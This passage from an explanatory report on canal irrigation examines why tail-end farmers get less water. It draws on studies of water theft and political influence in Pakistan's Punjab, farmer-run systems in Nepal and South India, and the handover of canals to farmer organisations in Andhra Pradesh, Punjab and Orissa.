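Between 2006 and 2014 the head's ratio was higher than the tail's by an average of 0.053, or about 8 per cent of the tail's average. The statistical estimates instead use the proportional gap on each channel, and by that measure the head's ratio was about 31 per cent higher. The second figure is much larger because a few tails were very dry. For example, if the head has a ratio of 0.7 on all ten channels, and the tail has 0.7 on nine of them and 0.05 on the tenth, the average gap is 0.065, or 10 per cent of the average tail ratio. Averaging the proportional gaps in logarithms puts the head 30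 per cent ahead.

On about 7 per cent of the real channels, the tail's ratio was less than half the head's. So the typical tail-end farmer lost a little water compared with the head, but a minority lost more than half.

The next table shows how these proportional gaps changed with a shift in influence of one standard deviation, a common measure of how much something varies. For the water estimates, a shift of that size roughly doubles or halves the head's relative influence. The percentages are converted from Jacoby and Mansuri's logarithms.

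| Relative influence | Head's advantage in water | Head's advantage in land value |
|---|---:|---:|
| Shifted towards the tail | 17% | 3% |
| Average | 31% | 12% |
| Shifted towards the head | 48% | 22% |

The shift towards the head would reduce the tail's water by at most about 11 per cent. The loss would be that large only if the head's own ratio stayed the same.

Suppose, for illustration, that an acre at the head is worth Rs 1 million. An acre at the tail would then be worth about Rs 890,000 at average influence. That value would fall to Rs 820,000 if influence shifted towards the head and rise to Rs 970,000 if it shifted towards the tail. The average tail-end family in the survey owned 8.9 acres, so it would lose more than Rs 600,000 in land value if influence shifted towards the head.

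Landholdings at the head and the tail also had roughly equal and opposite effects, as the model predicts. The tail's landholdings seemed to affect water somewhat more than the head's did, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Holding office had no detectable effect on water flow, much as in Chishtian, but it helped explain land values. Perhaps office-holders can protect a group's water in ways that land buyers notice but gauges at the ends of a channel don't measure. Or an office may raise the price of nearby land for reasons unrelated to irrigation, such as a better road. The result for landholdings is better supported because it appears in both the flow records and the land values. The published abstract mentions only land ownership as the measure of influence.

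### What equal influence would not fix

On the average channel, the tail had very slightly more influence than the head, but the head still received 31 per cent more water. Jacoby and Mansuri's estimates therefore show what happens when influence is unequal, but they do not imply that equal influence would give the tail its full share.

In the model, some theft continues even when farmers have equal influence, because the official can profit from it. Even without bribery, silt and irregular flows would favour farmers at the head of the canal. Jacoby and Mansuri cannot say how much of the remaining gap comes from theft and how much from these physical causes.

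Political influence had little effect on overall inequality in land wealth. The richest 10 per cent of landed households in the survey held about half of that wealth, and the distribution hardly changed when Jacoby and Mansuri recalculated land values without the effect of influence. Landowners at the head and tail of a channel had similar influence on average, and a powerful landlord's extra water also raised the value of the smallest farm on his outlet. Influence mainly moved wealth between groups of neighbours along the same channel, each of which included large and small farmers.

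### Is it really influence?

Arif Anwar, who headed the Pakistan office of the International Water Management Institute, doubted that theft was the main problem. Dialogue Earth's *Irrigation in Pakistan* reports that he found little "factual evidence" for tail-end farmers' complaints. He thought crops looked greener at the head because canal water seeps into the ground there and improves the wells.

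Wells probably explain some of the difference in land values. Jacoby and Mansuri found that groundwater was slightly deeper and saltier at the tail, and that land at the head was worth more where the head had more wells relative to the tail. But the effect of influence was just as large after they allowed for wells. Anwar's explanation also cannot account for the gap in the flow records, which measure only the water in the canal.

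Large holdings might result from good water rather than cause it. Azam and Rinaudo expect upstream farmers to grow richer over time even if everyone starts equal, and rich farmers can buy land. Two facts count against this as the main explanation. Families at the tail owned slightly more land on average than those at the head, 8.9 acres against 8.4. Land also changes hands slowly in Punjab, where purchases over the ten years before the 2010 agricultural census came to only 1.4 per cent of the total. Even so, landholdings are not random, and a difference between head and tail that the survey did not record could still affect both land and water.

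Inequality itself might also explain the tail's water shortage, since very unequal farmers may find it harder to cooperate. Jacoby and Mansuri controlled for land inequality along the whole channel, and their results hardly changed. A channel can be very unequal whether its big landlords are at the head or the tail, but the two cases should have opposite effects on the tail's water.

Das and Dutta (2023) argue in *Decentralization and Spatial (Mis-)Allocation of Irrigation Water* that farmers closest to the canal in Orissa, in eastern India, take too much water because the department cannot watch every farmer. This explanation does not involve political influence, though they did find that distant farmers fared worse where land was distributed more unequally. But they measured distance from the canal to the farm, within areas of a few hundred hectares, and relied on farmers' memories of how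 often water had arrived. Their result may therefore reflect conflicts among neighbours rather than between farmers at the two ends of a long channel.

Weak monitoring could well explain why farmers at the head of the canal take more water even when influence is equal, but not why the gap widens when the bigger landowners are at the head and narrows when they are at the tail. Weak monitoring and political influence are compatible explanations, because influential landowners have more to gain from their influence when officials can plausibly say they saw nothing.

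Trade in water is easier to rule out. If farmers at the tail could buy their water back from farmers at the head, the payments would still make land at the head worth more. But there would be no shortage at the tail, and the canal's flows would not depend on who was influential.

### What the gauges miss

Jacoby and Mansuri infer bribery from a pattern that their model predicts, since neither the survey nor the flow records include data on bribes. Other kinds of pressure could produce the same pattern. A landlord might threaten an official with a transfer, or send armed men to guard an outlet, without bribing anyone. The results are good evidence that powerful landowners get their neighbours more water, but much weaker evidence of how they do it.

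The flow records also come from the Irrigation Department, whose staff had reason to hide shortages. If they hid any, the real gap is larger than the recorded one.

Both ends of the channels were short of water. The average gap and its percentage imply that tail-end farmers received about 65 per cent of their authorised water and head-end farmers about 70 per cent. Most of the shortage at the tail therefore arose before the water entered the channel. A dry river or an optimistic official plan could explain this, but so could theft from the larger canals upstream. Such theft would reduce deliveries at both ends, so comparing the two would reveal little of it.

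Farmers in Rahim Yar Khan, at the southern end of Punjab, told Dialogue Earth that serving and retired army personnel had diverted an entire canal to grow rice and sugar cane in the desert. One landowner, Bilal Israel Khan, said he had harvested no cotton that year and estimated that water theft had cost him 40 to 50 million rupees. He said many farmers paid heavy bribes just to get their own share of water, and had found clerics to assure them that Islam allows such bribes.

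Abdul Sattar of the Punjab Irrigation Department said the district needed 1,900 cubic feet of water per second and was getting 554. That is 29 per cent, far below the average in the flow records, but the 1,900 is what farmers demanded rather than the authorised flow. Sattar also said the reservoirs were nearly empty, so theft cannot explain the whole shortage. He did not deny that people were stealing water, and said those who were caught paid a fine of about a thousand rupees, or seven dollars, and were free the next day.

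## Do canals run by their own users serve the tail better?

Farmers run most of Nepal's irrigation themselves. Their canals contribute about three times as much to irrigated farming as the government's, according to Regmi's research review, *Self-Governance in Farmer-Managed Irrigation Systems in Nepal*. Researchers there can therefore compare government canals with many self-governed systems, whose users make, monitor and enforce their own rules. On average, the farmers get water to the tail more reliably. It is harder to tell how much self-government contributes to this, because the two kinds of canal also differ in size, age and construction.

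### Why users might do better

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the Nobel prize in economics in 2009, made the best-known case for self-government. Farmers know which fields are sandy or lie too high for the water to reach easily, and they lose their crops if the canal fails. They can also choose and pay their own monitor, and replace him if he favours his friends.

A department's staff get their salaries whether or not the water arrives. Tang and Ostrom, in *The Governance and Management of Irrigation Systems*, studied the agencies that ran 14 government systems and found that all but one, in Taiwan, got most of their money from the government. In the Pakistani province they describe, the irrigation department received a fixed sum for each kilometre of canal above a certain capacity, set by formulas that were often decades old. Its engineers could account for every rupee and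 still leave farmers dissatisfied. Officials usually lived far from the fields, and they held general meetings with farmers in only two of the 14 systems.

Farmers on the Raj Kulo canal in Nepal meet every May to plan repairs, elect officials if necessary, revise the rules and review the accounts. In Chiang Mai, Thailand, the irrigation headmen keep some of the fines they collect, so they have a reason to catch offenders. Farmers at Nabagram in Bangladesh employ a distributor who moves the water from one block of fields to the next, so they don't have to trust their neighbours to stop taking water on time.

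A simple formula, which is a gloss on Tang and Ostrom's argument, shows why a nearby monitor matters. A farmer who cares only about money will leave the water alone if

$$q \times F > g$$

where $g$ is what he would gain by stealing it, $q$ is the chance that someone catches him and $F$ is the fine.

Suppose the stolen water is worth Rs 400. If a village guard catches half of all thefts, any fine above Rs 800 will deter the farmer. If a department patrol catches one theft in fifty, the fine has to exceed Rs 20,000. A patrolman who did catch someone could then ask for almost Rs 20,000 to overlook the theft. Tang and Ostrom warn that officials may use the threat of heavy fines to demand bribes. A village guard can take bribes too, but the smaller fine limits how much he can demand, and the people who employ him live close enough to notice.

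Farmers' own leaders are not always honest. *Politics of irrigation*, a book review in Down To Earth, mentions a users' association in Nepal that lost farmers' support through corruption and unresolved conflicts, though the state had handed over that canal.

### Forty-seven case studies

Tang (1989), in *Institutions and Collective Action in Irrigation Systems*, compared farmer-run and agency-run canals using 47 detailed case studies, and published more of the results in 1992. The cases came from 15 countries, according to *Unequal Irrigators* (Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson, 2002). Farmers ran 29 of the systems, agencies ran 14, and four had some other arrangement. Tang recorded whether irrigators mostly obeyed the rules and whether the canal was in good repair, which are only indirect signs of how much water the tail received.

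The most useful comparison is among the 14 agency-run systems. In eight of them, farmers also had an organisation of their own that made rules for their watercourse, and six of those eight did well on both measures. In the other six, the agency made all the rules, and none did well on both. If local organisation made no difference, the chance that all six successes would fall among those eight systems would be

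$$\frac{\binom{8}{6}}{\binom{14}{6}} = \frac{28}{3003} \approx 0.009$$

or less than one in a hundred. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, even with so few cases. But this simple count makes no allowance for size or terrain, and some places may both encourage farmers to organise and make a canal easier to run.

Two groups of farmers on the same government project in Thailand cooperated to different degrees. At Amphoe Choke Chai, natural flooding gave farmers enough water, and few joined the organisation the department had encouraged them to form. At Kaset Samakee, near the head of the project, the canal was reliable but was the farmers' only source of water, and their porous soil lost water unless they moved it quickly. Most of them kept to the schedule and helped clear the ditches. Both groups dealt with the same department, so local conditions probably explain much of the difference.

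Tang also noted whether each system had a disadvantaged group, usually the tail-end farmers. Fewer than a third of the systems with such a group did well on both measures, while most of the systems without one did. Neglect of the tail may have caused the poor performance or been part of it.

### The Nepal comparisons

Ostrom first went to Nepal in the late 1980s to evaluate a decentralisation programme for USAID. She found the programme remarkably centralised and persuaded the agency to fund a study of irrigation instead. Her team began by coding 135 case studies, then visited 80 systems to check their coding, fill gaps and add new cases. John Ambler of the Ford Foundation, which paid for the visits, worried that farmer-run systems might be doing better only because they were small, so the team added some larger farmer-run systems and some smaller government ones.

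In a 1998 book, Wai Fung Lam analysed 127 of the systems, 104 of them run by farmers. The average system covered 399 hectares and had 585 users. He rated each one on its physical condition, water delivery and agricultural productivity. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom (2009) reports that the farmer-run systems did significantly better on all three after Lam allowed for environmental differences. Regmi adds that farmers on these systems followed the rules more and trusted each other nearly twice as much.

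The clearest figures on the tail come from a later version of the data, with 183 farmer-run and 48 agency-run systems. In *How Farmer Managed Irrigation Systems Build Social Capital*, Ostrom reports that 53 per cent of the farmer-run systems predictably delivered adequate water to the tail, compared with 11 per cent of the agency-run ones. If the percentages cover the whole sample, that is about 97 farmer-run systems and five agency-run ones. Regmi cites a finding by Ostrom and the economist Roy Gardner that in winter and spring, when rivers were low, three times as many farmer-run systems as agency-run ones got abundant water to the tail.

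Even so, nearly half of the farmer-run systems did not reliably get water to their tail ends. Ostrom acknowledged that some had failed completely and others had broken down after working well for a long time.

These figures are also less reliable than the gauge readings from Punjab, because researchers rated the systems from case studies, visits and conversations with farmers and officials. Whether water counts as adequate also depends partly on what a canal is supposed to irrigate, so an agency-run system may score badly partly because its official plan was too ambitious.

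### How a better weir can hurt the tail

Most of Nepal's agency-run systems had steel gates and other modern equipment. Contrary to what an engineer would expect, Lam found that systems with modern headworks (the structures that divert a river into a canal) did worse on all his measures, including the supply of water to the tail.

Ostrom's explanation is that a traditional weir of mud and wood needs frequent rebuilding, and farmers at the head rarely have enough labour to do it alone. They need the tail-end farmers, who can refuse to work unless they get water. A permanent weir removes most of this work, so the tail-end farmers lose their bargaining power. In *Coping with Asymmetries in the Commons*, Ostrom and Gardner (1993) argue that bargaining over upkeep can benefit both sides.

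The earlier example of ten outlets shows how this could happen. A first unit of water yields ten sacks of grain at any outlet and a second yields four. Suppose rebuilding a traditional weir takes 100 days' work a year and the five head outlets can spare only 60 days between them. A concrete weir needs just 20 days. (These figures are invented, like the yields.)

| | Traditional weir | Concrete weir |
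|---|---:|---:|
| Days of work needed each year | 100 | 20 |
| Work by each head outlet (days) | 10 | 4 |
| Work by each tail outlet (days) | 10 | 0 |
| Grain at each head outlet (sacks) | 10 | 14 |
| Grain at each tail outlet (sacks) | 10 | 0 |
| Grain along the whole canal (sacks) | 100 | 70 |

With the concrete weir, farmers at the head work less and harvest more, but the canal as a whole produces 30 per cent less grain. The example exaggerates the power of tail farmers under the traditional weir, because head farmers would need to offer them only enough water to make the work worthwhile, which could be less than an equal share. But it fits Ostrom's observation that farmers tend to divide water more equally on systems that need a lot of labour.

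Ostrom found that systems with fully lined canals performed well because less water leaked away before reaching the tail, so modern construction does not always hurt farmers there. Those farmers can offer money as well as labour. But she points out that the government did not collect water fees consistently or spend them on the canal they came from, so farmers at the head did not need the tail's money either.

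Part of the gap between 53 and 11 per cent may come from the government's concrete weirs rather than from who runs the canal. Farmers running their own canal with a concrete weir could also neglect its tail, unless they found another way to make those at the head depend on those at the tail.

### What the controls leave out

Ostrom says that farmer-run systems in Nepal still did better after her team controlled for size, slope and other physical characteristics. This is good evidence that the gap is not entirely due to farmers having small canals on easy ground. But the percentages for the tail are averages without those controls, so they don't show how large the gap would be between otherwise similar canals.

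Controlling for size also works only within the range of sizes in the sample. The average system in Lam's data covered about as much land as eight outlets on the Tungabhadra canal, a tiny part of the area that canal serves. Farmers on a few hundred hectares can walk to the weir and recognise whoever is at a gate. Prachanda Pradhan's 1983 study of the Chhatis Mauja scheme in Nepal showed that farmers can also manage a large system for decades, but one success does not show how often other large systems would succeed under farmer management.

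Terrain can affect both how well an irrigation system performs and how closely its farmers follow the rules. Regmi compared farmer-run systems in the Chitwan district on two kinds of river. Rivers running east to west were fairly flat and flowed all year, while those running north to south were steep, seasonal and liable to change course. The systems on the flat rivers were in better repair and grew more crops. Farmers on the steep rivers followed their rules more closely, perhaps because carelessness would have done them more harm. Someone who judged by harvests alone might have credited good governance for results that were due to the river.

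A system's age may also matter. According to *An Institutional Analysis of the Effects of Different Modes of Assistance* (1998), some of Nepal's farmer-run systems have operated for centuries. Their users have had a long time to find workable rules, which users of newer canals may not have found yet.

A related problem is that a survey of working systems would miss most failed user-run canals, because they tend to disappear. Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson point out that if farmers cannot organise a canal, or fall out badly enough, no system will be left for a researcher to study. A badly run government canal can survive for decades on public money. In Maharashtra, community water councils called Pani Panchayats won a reputation for innovation but later collapsed. Narayanmoorthi, in *Decline of Pani Panchayats*, attributes the collapse mainly to weak rule enforcement and conflict resolution, and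 to a lack of government support.

A rough calculation suggests that missing failures are unlikely to explain the whole gap in Nepal. About 97 farmer-run systems served their tails well. If these were only 11 per cent of all the farmer-run systems ever tried, the total would be about 880, and nearly four would have vanished for every one in the sample. A smaller number of missing failures could still narrow the gap considerably. If one system had vanished for every one in the sample, the success rate would fall from 53 to about 27 per cent. The sample was also not random, so the original case studies may over-represent successful systems.

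Comparing the same place before and after a change of management avoids some of these problems. In the Dang district of Nepal, five farmer-run systems all received adequate water before the Chiregad Irrigation Project replaced them with one system that had permanent headworks and lined canals. The department appointed a new users' committee that included none of the old systems' water managers. Afterwards, only three of the five villages received water consistently. Differences between sites can't explain the decline, but the project changed the headworks and the management together, so their effects can't be separated. Ostrom also used the case as an example of an intervention that went wrong, so it may not be typical.

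Experiments provide another check, because researchers can set the rules each group faces. In her Nobel lecture, Ostrom describes laboratory games in which eight people shared a resource and would earn the most by putting in a total of 36 tokens. The standard theory of self-interested behaviour predicted that they would put in 64, and people who could not talk to each other put in even more. Groups did much better once they could talk. Those that also chose to set up their own fines earned about 90 per cent of the possible maximum, though more cooperative groups may have been more likely to do so.

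Researchers ran a similar game about cutting trees with villagers in Colombia. Players in five villages could discuss what to do, while players in five others faced an outside rule that set the best level of use, with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection each round. Those under the rule took more than those who could talk. This supports Ostrom's view that weak enforcement from outside can be worse than letting users talk. But no player in these games stood upstream of another, whereas farmers at the head of a canal can break an agreement and still get their water first.

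### Village Republics

*Village Republics* (Wade, 1988) describes villages on state canals in the same area of South India where Wade had studied corrupt engineers. Farmers in some villages set up and paid for joint arrangements to manage irrigation and grazing. They hired "common irrigators" to share out water among the fields, so individual farmers did not have to. Other villages nearby had no such arrangements.

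Wade argues that villages organised mainly because they risked losing crops. They were more likely to organise if they were towards the tail of the irrigation system and had soil fertile enough to support many livestock. A village near the head could usually get water easily, so its farmers had less reason to hire guards and hold meetings. Having many livestock presumably increased the risk too, since the animals could wander into standing crops.

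In *The Management of Common Property Resources*, Wade (1986) explains how these farmers could escape the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the dilemma, people choose without knowing what others have chosen and cannot change their minds afterwards. But villagers share water season after season, can usually see who is cheating and can agree on penalties. A farmer can therefore start by obeying the rules and stop if others break them. He may gain nothing by cheating if he expects everyone else to cheat in response.

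A severe drought tested this in one village, where farmers had reason to fear that anyone who obeyed the rules would get no water. The village council hired more water guards and sent the village crier to warn people not to interfere with the common irrigators. Offenders faced heavy fines and had to plead their case in public. Wade interprets these measures as an attempt to reassure farmers that nobody would gain by cheating first.

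Within the village, the council did much of what Wade wanted the irrigation department to do for the whole canal, but the village still depended on the department for its water. Tang and Ostrom discuss one of Wade's villages, Kottapalle, where most department officials did not know the farmers' organisation existed. When water was scarce, its leaders could collect money from members to lobby those officials for more. Some of that money presumably paid for the kind of bribes Wade described elsewhere. The organisation's employees also made sure that villages upstream did not block the flow.

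A village that secured its own water did not necessarily help the next one down the canal. In the earlier example, the first eight of ten outlets took one and a quarter units each and left the last two dry. Suppose the village at the ninth outlet sends guards upstream and holds the fifth to eighth outlets to one unit each. That frees one unit, which the ninth outlet takes, and the tenth is still dry. If the tenth village also sent guards and held the first four outlets to one unit each, every village would get its legal share, but two would be paying guards to get it.

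These villages show that farmers can govern themselves on a badly run state canal, but not that they could replace the department. No village could repair the main canal or decide how much water left the reservoir. Their organisations existed partly because the department was unreliable, and would have had less to do under a good one.

### Inequality and who makes the rules

Bardhan (2000), in *Irrigation and Cooperation*, studied a random sample of 48 irrigation communities, each in a different village of Tamil Nadu, the state south of Andhra Pradesh. Half drew water from canals and half from tanks (small reservoirs). The average community had 53 households with about a third of a hectare each. The government nominally controlled all the systems, but most communities managed their own water through informal traditional arrangements. Random sampling is an advantage over the Nepal data, which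 depend on which systems earlier researchers found interesting.

Channels were in worse repair where landholdings were more unequal, but inequality had no detectable effect on whether farmers obeyed the rules for sharing water. Conflicts over water within a village were most common at middling levels of inequality. Where land is very unequal, a dominant landowner may gain enough from a working canal to pay for its upkeep himself. He may also be powerful enough that his neighbours do not complain, in which case the lack of conflict is weak evidence that they are getting their water.

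Other surveys suggest that inequality usually makes cooperation harder. In the 27 cases where Tang could judge the spread of incomes, irrigators obeyed the rules and kept the canal in good repair in 89 per cent of the systems with low inequality, 75 per cent of those with moderate inequality and 17 per cent of those with high inequality. In Nepal, Lam found that water delivery was worse where incomes were very unequal. But the location of the rich farmers may also matter. A Nepali system described by Ostrom and Gardner had its richer farmers at the tail and was better maintained than systems with poorer tails. This fits Jacoby and Mansuri's finding in Punjab that big landowners at the tail narrowed the gap in water.

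Bardhan also asked who had made the rules. Village elites broke the rules less often when they had written them. Ordinary farmers spoke better of the system, and of their neighbours' behaviour, when they believed the community had made the rules together, rather than the elite or the government. Compliance was highest under these jointly made rules. This supports Ostrom's argument, though villagers who already get along may find it easier both to write rules together and to obey them.

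Communities also cooperated better when a rule required households to contribute to maintenance in proportion to their land. Unequal villages were more likely to have such a rule, and asking more of bigger landowners may have kept inequality from causing more trouble there.

One of Bardhan's results seems to conflict with Wade's. Communities at the tail of a larger system behaved no differently from others once he allowed for their other characteristics. *Water Community* (2000), a chapter based on a survey in the same state, reports more cooperation where farmers had access to water for longer, whereas Wade found more organisation where farmers risked losing their crops. The findings may be compatible, because Wade looked mainly at whether villages had organisations, while Bardhan looked at how well they maintained channels, obeyed rules and avoided conflict. A village may hire guards because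 it is short of water and still quarrel over the little it gets. The chapter also reports more cooperation in small groups, in communities that employed guards and in those that competed with other villages for water, much as Wade's account would suggest.

Farmers with other options cooperated less. In Bardhan's survey, villages with better links to towns had worse maintenance and more rule-breaking. *Designing Collective Action*, which followed 213 households in six Tamil Nadu villages from 1979–80 to 2005–06, argues that private bore wells with free electricity weakened richer farmers' interest in managing water collectively. A landowner with his own well can ignore village meetings, and poorer farmers at the tail may lose the neighbour with the most influence with the department.

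Giné, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Decentralized Decision-Making*, found that farmers often do not organise even when they have money for a shared project. They randomly assigned 240 villages in Telangana to receive either a programme to build field channels or cash for each farmer, at the same total cost. Only 20 per cent of the villages that received cash built any field channels. Some may have had better uses for the money, but the preliminary results suggest that villages like Wade's, which organised without outside help, may be the exception.

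## What happens when a state hands canals to farmers?

The success of farmers in sharing water fairly on canals they had built themselves suggested that they might also do so on the lower parts of a government system. Under a reform called irrigation management transfer, the state hands its smaller canals to elected farmer organisations. The irrigation department usually keeps the dam and the main canal, and decides how much water to release. International lenders promoted the idea, and more than 50 countries adopted some version of it, according to *Cooperation by water users*, an article from the International Water Management Institute.

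Tail-end farmers could gain from the transfer of canals to farmers, since a neighbour on a committee is easier to complain to than an engineer in a distant office. They could also lose, because head-end farmers vote too, and a powerful landlord may find a committee of his neighbours easier to influence than a department. Studies of two large reforms reached opposite results. Water theft increased after the transfer in Pakistan's Punjab, while farmers far from the canal in the Indian state of Orissa reported getting more water.

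### What Andhra Pradesh handed over

Andhra Pradesh, where Wade had studied corrupt engineers, passed one of the best-known transfer laws in 1997. According to Madhav (2007), in *Irrigation reforms in Andhra Pradesh*, the law was meant to address the fact that farmers were using nearly a third less irrigation than the state had paid to create, and that supplies differed greatly between the head and the tail. Politicians resisted the law at first, but Rao (2007), in *Participatory Irrigation Management (PIM) in Andhra Pradesh*, reports that all parties gradually accepted it because it promised to empower farmers.

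Under the Farmers' Management of Irrigation Systems Act of Andhra Pradesh (1997), the landholders on a group of small canals form a water users' association. The presidents of five or more associations make up a distributary committee. On canals irrigating more than 10,000 hectares, the presidents of those committees form a project committee for the whole system. The table shows how the Act, as later amended, divides the work.

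| Task | Farmer organisations | Government |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal water plan for the whole project | Approve it | Engineers prepare it |
| Sharing water among outlets | Draw up the turns and regulate the flow | Attaches an engineer to each organisation |
| Maintenance of the smaller canals | Plan the works and carry them out | Sets conditions and approves contracts |
| Water tax | Help to collect it | Returns a share as a grant |
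| Punishing water theft | Monitor the flow and settle disputes | Engineers decide whether to prosecute |

On paper, the handover reduced both of the Executive Engineer's sources of illegal income. Farmers would award some maintenance contracts and decide whose turn it was to get water. They could inspect their association's accounts, and nobody with a current contract from a farmer organisation could sit on its committee.

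But the organisations still depended on the state for most of their money, and later amendments tightened the state's control. Their maintenance work has been subject to government conditions since 2005, and they have needed an official's approval before signing a contract since 2018. Farmers now choose committee members by consensus rather than by formal ballot. If they can't agree, they use a simple procedure such as a show of hands, which could let a landlord see how his neighbours vote. The government can remove an office-holder, who is then barred from office for six years.

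The rules on water theft still give engineers discretion that they can trade for bribes. Breaking the water schedule can bring two years in prison and a fine of Rs 5,000, but only an officer of at least Executive Engineer rank can start a prosecution. A slightly more junior engineer can instead settle the case for a payment of up to Rs 10,000. A farmer caught breaking the schedule therefore has good reason to negotiate with the engineer, much as he did before the reform.

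The Act doesn't reserve committee seats for the tail. Each association has six to twelve territorial constituencies with one member each, so the tail will normally have some members but could easily be in a minority.

### Punjab: more theft after transfer

Pakistan began its reform in the same year. In *The impact of water users associations on the productivity of irrigated agriculture*, Mekonnen describes its three layers. Provincial irrigation departments were to become financially independent authorities in charge of the river barrages, Area Water Boards would run the main canals, and farmer organisations would run the distributaries and minors. The farmer organisations had to monitor the rotation, mediate disputes and collect water taxes.

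Only part of Punjab had made the change by 2014, which allowed Jacoby and colleagues to compare transferred and untransferred channels. According to a 2018 article in the newspaper Dawn, they had gauge readings from 2006 to 2014 for 1,007 channels under 394 farmer organisations and 1,853 that the department still ran. They looked at changes over time, because the transferred channels might have been better or worse from the start. In simplified form,

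$$\text{effect of transfer} = (G_1 - G_0)_{\text{transferred}} - (G_1 - G_0)_{\text{untransferred}}$$

where $G$ is the head's delivery performance ratio minus the tail's, measured before the transfer ($G_0$) and after it ($G_1$). Suppose the gap grew from 0.05 to 0.12 on transferred channels and from 0.05 to 0.07 on the others. (These figures are invented.) A dry river or some other province-wide change could explain the 0.02 that both groups share, and the remaining 0.05 would be the effect of the transfer.

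This comparison works only if the two groups of channels would have changed by the same amount without the transfer. Brookings' *The elusive promise of local governance*, by one of the researchers, describes how they made that more likely. They compared channels whose farmer organisations formed early with those whose organisations formed late, and they compared transferred channels with nearby untransferred ones across an administrative boundary.

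Transfer substantially increased theft. Theft rose most on channels with larger landowners at the head, which the researchers identified by matching villages in the agricultural census to each end of a channel. *Decentralization and redistribution* (Jacoby, Mansuri and Fatima 2018), an earlier version of the study, suggests that the reform gave local elites more influence over disputes about water. Under the department, farmers lobbied the official's superiors, who also heard from people elsewhere, but after the transfer they lobbied a committee from their own channel.

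The Brookings article estimates that the transfer raised the value of head-end land by 9 per cent. The separate figure of 11 per cent is how much more head-end land was worth than tail-end land on channels that the department still ran. The 9 per cent also doesn't measure the amount of wealth redistributed, which depends on the tail's losses as well. In another invented example, head-end land rises from 100 to 109 and tail-end land falls from 90 to 78, so the head gains 9 and the tail loses 12. The abstract of the published study reports a substantial redistribution from tail to head, without giving a percentage, and a fall in agricultural surplus, so the losses were probably larger than the gains.

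The gauges measure missing water, and theft is only one possible explanation for it. A new farmer organisation with little money might have neglected to clear silt, which would also leave the tail short. Department staff may also have had less reason to hide shortages once farmers were in charge. Either could account for part of the increase in recorded shortages, but neither easily explains why the increase was larger where the big landowners were upstream. Silt, for example, would also cause shortages on canals run by small farmers.

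### Orissa: more water for distant farmers

Orissa passed its law in 2002 and gradually set up elected water councils, called Pani Panchayats, across the state. A typical council covers 300 to 600 hectares and about 15 outlets. The farmers at each outlet elect three committee members, one each from the upper, middle and lower reaches, and the three take turns representing the outlet on the council.

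Every canal in Das and Dutta's 2019 survey already had a council, so they compared councils that had been through one, two or three terms, normally six years each, rather than places with and without a council. They chose 80 councils at random in eight districts and interviewed 1,423 farmers. The department releases water in batches lasting seven to ten days, and farmers said how many batches had reached their main plot that season and ten years earlier.

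Without a council, a farmer one kilometre from the canal received about 1.6 fewer batches a season than a farmer right beside it. The average at the start was 7.2 batches. Each council term narrowed that gap by about 0.9 batches. (Das and Dutta's text gives 0.09, but their table implies ten times as much over a kilometre.) The result held when Das and Dutta compared each farmer only with his own past, which rules out fixed differences in soil or connections. It was not clear when they compared different councils in the same year.

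Farmers beside the canal also reported more water. By the same estimates, each extra term brought them 3.2 more batches, compared with 4.1 for farmers a kilometre away, though the 3.2 figure is imprecise. Farmers therefore shared most of the reported improvement regardless of their distance from the canal, although Das and Dutta's theory was that councils would stop those near it from taking too much. Perhaps the canals lost less water, or the department released more to places with established councils.

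The effects on income are harder to believe in full. Each term reduced the revenue loss associated with distance from the canal by 46 per cent. Distant farmers did not harvest more rice but sold it at a higher price, which Das and Dutta attribute to better grain from a more reliable water supply. Their estimates imply that a farmer a kilometre away had been earning about Rs 38,000 less than one beside the canal, when average revenue was about Rs 22,000. The direction of the effect may be right, but a straight line clearly does not fit these data at longer distances. Distant farmers did buy more land as the councils matured, which is some independent evidence that they were better off.

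The improvement was concentrated where landholdings were more unequal. In those councils, farmers had lost about two batches for each kilometre of distance, and each term restored about one. Where holdings were more equal, distance had made little difference and the councils changed little.

Das and Dutta think the councils worked because farmers could complain to them. About four-fifths of farmers spoke to a council member at least once a season, including all those more than 1.5 kilometres from the canal. The gains were larger among farmers who kept in touch. But the survey recorded these contacts only in 2019, and farmers may talk more to a council that has already helped them. Das and Dutta also tested whether the gains came from councils spending more on canals as they gained experience, but the evidence for this was weak.

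### Why the results differ

The studies differ in almost everything that could affect the answer.

| | Punjab | Orissa |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of water | Daily gauge readings at both ends of a channel | Farmers' reports, some from ten years earlier |
| Comparison | Transferred and untransferred channels | More and fewer terms of a council |
| Area under one organisation | Roughly 7,500 hectares | 300 to 600 hectares |
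| Average landholding | 8.4 to 8.9 acres per family (untransferred channels) | 2.8 acres per farmer |

The Punjab area is a rough calculation from the province's total irrigated land and number of channels.

Farmers' memories of a season ten years ago are less reliable than gauges. Ordinary forgetting would mostly make a real effect harder to find in Das and Dutta's results. It would be worse if distant farmers who liked their council remembered the years before it as drier than they were, because that would exaggerate the council's benefit. Comparing each farmer with his own past doesn't remove this error, since he may have misremembered that past. Nobody has checked the Orissa reports against measured flows, and the department there does not meter its canals.

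The Punjab study also has a stronger comparison because it includes channels that the department ran throughout, so it can measure the effect of transfer. The Orissa study compares older councils with younger ones. Both results could be right if councils start badly and improve with practice, since the Punjab readings end in 2014, when many organisations were still fairly new. Neither study tests this explanation directly.

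Scale may matter even more. An Orissa council covers a few hundred hectares, where many farmers may know each other, while a Punjab organisation might run two or three channels, each several kilometres long. A committee could improve sharing among neighbours and still fail to restrain a landlord ten kilometres upstream. The Punjab gauges would not detect better sharing among neighbours, because they stand only at the ends of the channel, and the Orissa survey provides little evidence about control over distant landlords. No study has compared small and large organisations under the same law.

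Orissa's rule that each reach elects its own member might have protected distant farmers, but it has not given them an equal share of council seats. If the three members at each outlet took turns on the council, about a third of its members would come from each reach. In the survey, 43 per cent came from the upper reach and 22 per cent from the lower. Every council followed the same rule, so Das and Dutta could not test whether holding about a fifth of the seats left tail-end farmers better off than holding none.

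In Orissa, too, council members were richer than the farmers they represented, with an average of 4.9 acres of land compared with 2.8. But few people there could have taken over the organisation with the kind of power that landlords with thousands of hectares had in southern Punjab. The gap in landholding between members and farmers was also smaller in councils that had been through more terms.

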